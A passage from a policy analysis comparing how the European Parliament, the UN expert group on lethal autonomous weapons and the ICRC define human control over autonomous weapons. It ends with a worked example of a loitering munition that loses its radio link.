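The other reading is that members wanted as much autonomy as possible below a fixed limit. Under this reading, drones may navigate, fly in swarms and propose targets by themselves, but a human must order any strike that could kill. Many of the requests fit this, such as the call in paragraph 9 for AI-guided interception of hostile drones, since shooting down an unmanned aircraft does not normally involve lethal force. Paragraph 180 also comes under the heading "Governance, ethics and international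 law", where one would expect limits on the rest of the text.

The second reading is the better interpretation, because otherwise paragraph 180 would have no effect, but it has a practical weakness. Armies want autonomy in drones largely because jamming cuts the link to the operator, and members themselves stressed that drones must work under "barrage jamming". A drone that has lost its link cannot receive permission to fire, so it must either break off the attack, which makes the autonomy much less useful, or attack without a human in the loop.

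In paragraph 142, Members stressed the importance of wire guidance, in which a fibre-optic cable joins the drone to its operator and jamming has no effect. They did not connect this with human control, although the cable allows a human to command each strike as long as the drone stays within range and the cable does not break. If paragraph 180 is a firm limit, research on such links deserves at least as much money as research on drones that can operate without them.

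A human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) examined military AI in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. It concluded that existing oversight satisfies a human-in-the-loop requirement in name, but that automation bias, opaque systems and political pressure undermine that oversight. Paragraph 180 assumes that the human in the loop will "ensure" meaningful control. The 2021 resolution was more careful, since it also warned against human decisions based only on a machine's recommendation.

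The drones resolution is vaguer about oversight and accountability than about keeping a human in the loop. Paragraph 269 supports using AI to combine data and coordinate many platforms at once "while ensuring human oversight", but does not specify what the overseer must be able to do. Paragraph 188 proposes a public education campaign, intended partly to "ensure political support for drone expansion", that would cover legal accountability. Paragraph 288 calls for a framework on the responsible use of defence technology, with attention to civilian harm and "accountability mechanisms". The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights would advise on it.

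That last request is the most substantial of the three, but it does not settle whether the operator, the commander or the manufacturer would answer for an unlawful strike. In 2021 the Parliament had at least insisted that the person responsible be identifiable. The framework would also apply only to missions under the EU's common security and defence policy. According to the resolution members had passed the day before, those missions have around 4,000 personnel, many of them civilian.

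## How does the Parliament's wording compare with that of the UN expert group and the Red Cross?

In September 2026 the GGE agreed a text that requires "control and human judgment" when armed forces use autonomous weapon systems. The text requires less than the Parliament's 2018 and 2021 resolutions. The ICRC is stricter than the Parliament on weapons that attack people, but more lenient on those that attack military vehicles.

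### Wording that nobody blocks

The Parliament needs only a majority, so it passed the 2021 resolution even though 274 members voted against it. The GGE decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its members therefore tend to agree on rules that every state thinks it already follows, or on phrases that opposing states can interpret differently.

One of the UN expert group's eleven guiding principles of 2019 states that human responsibility for decisions on using weapons "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This prevents an army from blaming the weapon, but leaves open whether the operator, the commander or the state is responsible. Another principle states that "human-machine interaction" may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, so a state that relies on careful programming before deployment can accept it as easily as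 one that wants a human to approve every strike.

The group's 2023 report is more practical. It obliges states to comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). It also advises them to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, but only "when necessary", so each state decides whether a limit is needed.

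From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between rounds. The November 2024 version included a ban on using LAWS without "context-appropriate" human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 version, the GGE's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" directly after the rule that armies may use LAWS only in accordance with humanitarian law. The qualifier "context-appropriate" is reasonable, since a ship's missile defence at sea needs less supervision than a drone over a city, but the army using the weapon would judge what the context requires.

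According to the Korean weekly 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), Pakistan's delegates distinguished judgement, the legal assessment of an attack, from control, the ability to act on that assessment. In their view, control can include specifying the area, the duration and the features of a target in advance. Specifying a target's features is a looser standard than the Parliament's 2018 definition, which requires control over each individual target.

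### The text of September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, or strictly in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair had proposed stopping the clock. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had agreed. The CCW has 128 parties, so this means that none of them objected. By the last morning, only 53 states had spoken individually in the formal meetings, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

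The new phrase is "control and human judgment". Presenting the report a week later, the chair said that it requires both to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly".

The word order was one of the most disputed points of the session. In the June draft, "human" came before both nouns. 한겨레21 reported that Portugal, Pakistan and others objected to the reversed order because a machine could then exercise the control without human involvement. Without "human" before "control", an army could argue that software which keeps a munition inside its permitted area counts as control.

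Türkiye accepted the report based on its own understanding of the phrase. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate told the closing meeting that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Such statements do not bind other states, but they show how little a government needs to change to accept the text.

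Paragraph 25 of the report also defines LAWS, as weapons and components that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with resulting loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines this definition. Its last part resembles the Parliament's 2014 phrase "without human intervention", but the Parliament wanted to ban whatever met its description, while the GGE uses its description only to determine which weapons the rules apply to. A LAWS in the GGE's sense can therefore be lawful. Under the Parliament's 2018 definition no LAWS is acceptable, but paragraph 34 of the 2021 resolution seems to use the term in the GGE's sense.

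The GGE's definition is usefully broad in that it depends on what a system can do and on whether people die, so it covers a weapon that attacks tanks and kills their crews. The European Defence Fund's exclusion, limited to "strikes against humans", may not cover such a weapon. EJIL: Talk! warns that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, the combination that makes up the weapon may change from one strike to the next, which makes it hard to know in advance which parts need human control.

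### The price of consensus

Several of the more specific safeguards disappeared in the last week. The June draft would have prohibited using LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. Israel objected that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm before an attack, but does not require users to foresee the weapon's own effects. The United States considered the clause redundant. Austria replied that the clause had been in the draft for a long time without objection and fully reflected existing law. According to 한겨레21, the final report also omits a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may carry out alone and a rule against changing its targets or mission without human approval.

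Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, design and development had also been removed. The chair said that the risk measures are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. That preserves part of the idea, but a requirement to "understand" is easier to meet than one to "predict" or "trace". The 2021 resolution, by contrast, requires that people be able to identify who made a decision, which is difficult without some record of what the machine did.

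Human Rights Watch noted that the report also refers only to humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts had covered all international law. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), from the previous December, affirms that human rights law also applies to these weapons. This matters most outside war, for instance when police or border guards use a sentry gun.

By the end of the session, 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, wanted to negotiate an instrument on the basis of the group's text. The CCW does not decide by majority vote. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a majority at the CCW review conference in November backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The paper's publisher, Lex International, favours a treaty. On 21 November the conference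 decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Experts have two years to write the instrument, and states have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026).

The Parliament's 2018 demand for "a legally binding instrument prohibiting" these weapons therefore remains unmet on both "legally binding" and "prohibiting". States that want a treaty have another route. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that a majority of the parties to the CCW can have a negotiating conference convened under Article 8. But the states with the most advanced weapons could decline to join the resulting treaty.

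### What the Red Cross wants to ban

In May 2021, the ICRC proposed banning unpredictable autonomous weapon systems, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also proposed banning systems designed or used to apply force against people. For all others, it proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, such as allowing them only where no civilians are present. Humans would also have to be able to supervise these weapons effectively, intervene in time and switch them off.

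The ICRC's proposed ban on attacking people applies even if an operator supervises the weapon. A sentry gun that selects and shoots people while a guard watches would therefore be illegal, whereas under the Parliament's 2018 definition its owner could argue that the guard has meaningful control. The ICRC is more permissive about vehicles. It accepts that a weapon may select a tank by itself within narrow limits, which is hard to reconcile with the Parliament's wording about human control over "individual targets".

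Before the GGE's last session, the ICRC (2026) asked states to keep all the elements in the draft and add two: a ban on systems designed or used to target humans directly, and a rule limiting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. The ICRC would not let a machine select a civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed, because the lorry becomes a military objective only through its use, which a sensor can easily misjudge.

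On 25 August 2026, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, renewed a joint appeal they had first made three years earlier. They warned that the world would soon cross a "moral red line" if machines began to target people on their own. Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) noted that they did not ask for a blanket ban. The Defence Fund's exclusion also applies only to strikes against humans. The ICRC would also regulate autonomous weapons that do not target people, which the exclusion does not cover.

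### The position of the EU governments

The EU's common position is older and shorter. Federica Mogherini presented it to the Parliament on 11 September 2018, and the EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* summarises it in four points. International law, including human rights law, applies to all weapons. Humans must decide on the use of lethal force, exert control over the lethal weapons they use and remain accountable for decisions over life and death. The CCW is the right framework for regulation. Policy should not hamper civilian research.

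The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, wrote that the resolution adopted the next day reflected this position. The resolution reflected it only in part, because the position's four points do not include a ban, a treaty, the word "meaningful" or control over individual targets. The position requires humans to decide on lethal force and so resembles paragraph 180 of the Parliament's 2026 drones resolution, which also concerns lethal force and does not mention target selection.

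EU governments disagreed in September 2026 about what should follow the GGE's report. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said that another round of discussion would resolve nothing. France was willing to negotiate but would accept a different mandate if that preserved consensus. The common position does not settle which course to take, since both keep the subject in the CCW.

### "Meaningful" or "appropriate"?

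The United States has long preferred another phrase. A Defense Department directive first issued in 2012 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have argued in Geneva that an operator may control every function of a weapon and still approve its proposals by reflex, exercising hardly any judgement. The campaign group Article 36 used almost the same example to argue for meaningful control. The two sides agree about the danger, but the American phrase allows a commander to exercise judgement once, before launch, and leave the rest to the machine.

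The directive also resembles the Defence Fund's exclusion in that both concern what a design allows, not what a human does with it.

Critics consider "meaningful" too vague for a legal rule, because two lawyers could disagree about the same weapon. Its defenders answer that specific limits can make an open standard concrete. The ICRC's limits on time, area and targets are possible examples. Humanitarian law already uses some open standards, such as the ban on attacks that would cause "excessive" civilian harm, which gives no number.

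Article 36 pointed out that "appropriate" is no more precise. The September session also gives reason to doubt that vagueness is the main obstacle. Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. The next day a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, describing traceability as the recording, preservation and reconstruction of a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. The terms disappeared anyway. Russia's delegate later said that states themselves should choose the forms and methods of control, and defining the terms would not resolve that objection.

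Stop Killer Robots worries instead that talks focused on legal compliance will play down the broader importance of meaningful human control. A machine that never broke the law of armed conflict would satisfy a compliance rule, but anyone who thinks machines should not choose whom to kill would still object to it.

### Five questions, three answers

The table applies the five questions for reading these texts. Years in the Parliament's column show which resolution contains the wording.

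| | Parliament | GGE | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the human do? | Decide, oversee and judge (2021); be in the loop (2026) | Exercise control and human judgement, directly or indirectly | Supervise, and be able to intervene and switch off in time |
| Over which function? | Selecting and attacking individual targets (2018, 2021); lethal force (2026) | Use of the weapon, as far as legal compliance requires | The specific attack |
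| At what moment? | "Including during deployment" (2018); at each use of lethal force (2026) | No fixed moment | Before the attack, through limits, and during it |
| Under what rule? | Call for a treaty ban (2018); principle addressed to states (2026) | Non-binding elements of a possible instrument | Proposed treaty with two bans and limits on other systems |
| Who is accountable? | States, parties to a conflict and individuals (2021) | States and people, never machines | States, and individuals with the necessary knowledge or intent |

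### A munition that loses its link

Suppose a commander sends a munition to spend thirty minutes searching a defined area for military vehicles. An operator can watch its progress by radio and call it off. After ten minutes, jamming cuts the link. The munition continues, finds a vehicle that matches its target profile and destroys it, killing the crew.

Whether the ban the Parliament wanted in 2014 would cover the munition depends on what "intervention" means. If launching the munition counts as intervention, the ban would not cover it. If intervention means approving the strike or being able to stop it, the ban would cover the munition, because it can strike after the link has failed.

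The 2018 resolution is clearer. The commander chose an area and a type of target but had no control over the individual vehicle, and after the jamming nobody could exercise control "during deployment". Because the munition is designed to continue without a radio link, its manufacturer would have a weak defence in arguing that it is under meaningful control whenever the radio works.

Paragraphs 27 and 34 of the 2021 resolution conflict, but both exclude this strike. Paragraph 27 reserves the decision to select a target and take lethal action for human operators, and no operator made that decision. Paragraph 34 allows LAWS only if a human can take command at any time, which the jamming made impossible. The January 2026 resolution also excludes the strike because it requires a human in the loop to approve lethal force, and a human approved only the launch.

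The Defence Fund could probably pay for the munition's development. The design includes a radio link, so the developer can claim that it offers the "possibility" of meaningful human control. An official could object that jamming is predictable and that a link which fails in battle offers no real possibility of control. But the developer could also argue that the munition strikes vehicles, not humans, and either argument would be enough if accepted.

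Under the GGE's text, the munition is a LAWS. The chair stated before the report's adoption that the definition includes a system that chooses its own targets within a category set by humans, and people died in this attack. It is much less clear whether the attack was permissible. The commander limited the time, the area and the type of target, which Italy could call indirect control and Türkiye could call sufficient. For the attack to be permissible, the commander must also have been able to judge before launch that it would comply with humanitarian law. Nobody could have called off the strike after launch if a bus full of civilians had stopped beside the vehicle. The GGE's text does not clearly prohibit accepting that risk at launch, so states would probably disagree about it.

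Applying the ICRC's proposal requires more facts. If the vehicle was a tank, it was a permissible type of target, and the ban on attacking people probably does not apply because the munition was targeting the vehicle. If it was a borrowed civilian lorry, the munition should not have been able to select it. Even with a tank, the operator could no longer supervise the weapon or switch it off. It is unclear whether the ICRC would tolerate a short interruption, but here the link was down when the munition selected its target and struck.

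If the software made the munition abandon its attack whenever it lost the link, the munition could meet the ICRC's requirement for supervision and the condition in paragraph 34. It would still fail the January 2026 test unless the operator also had to approve each strike.
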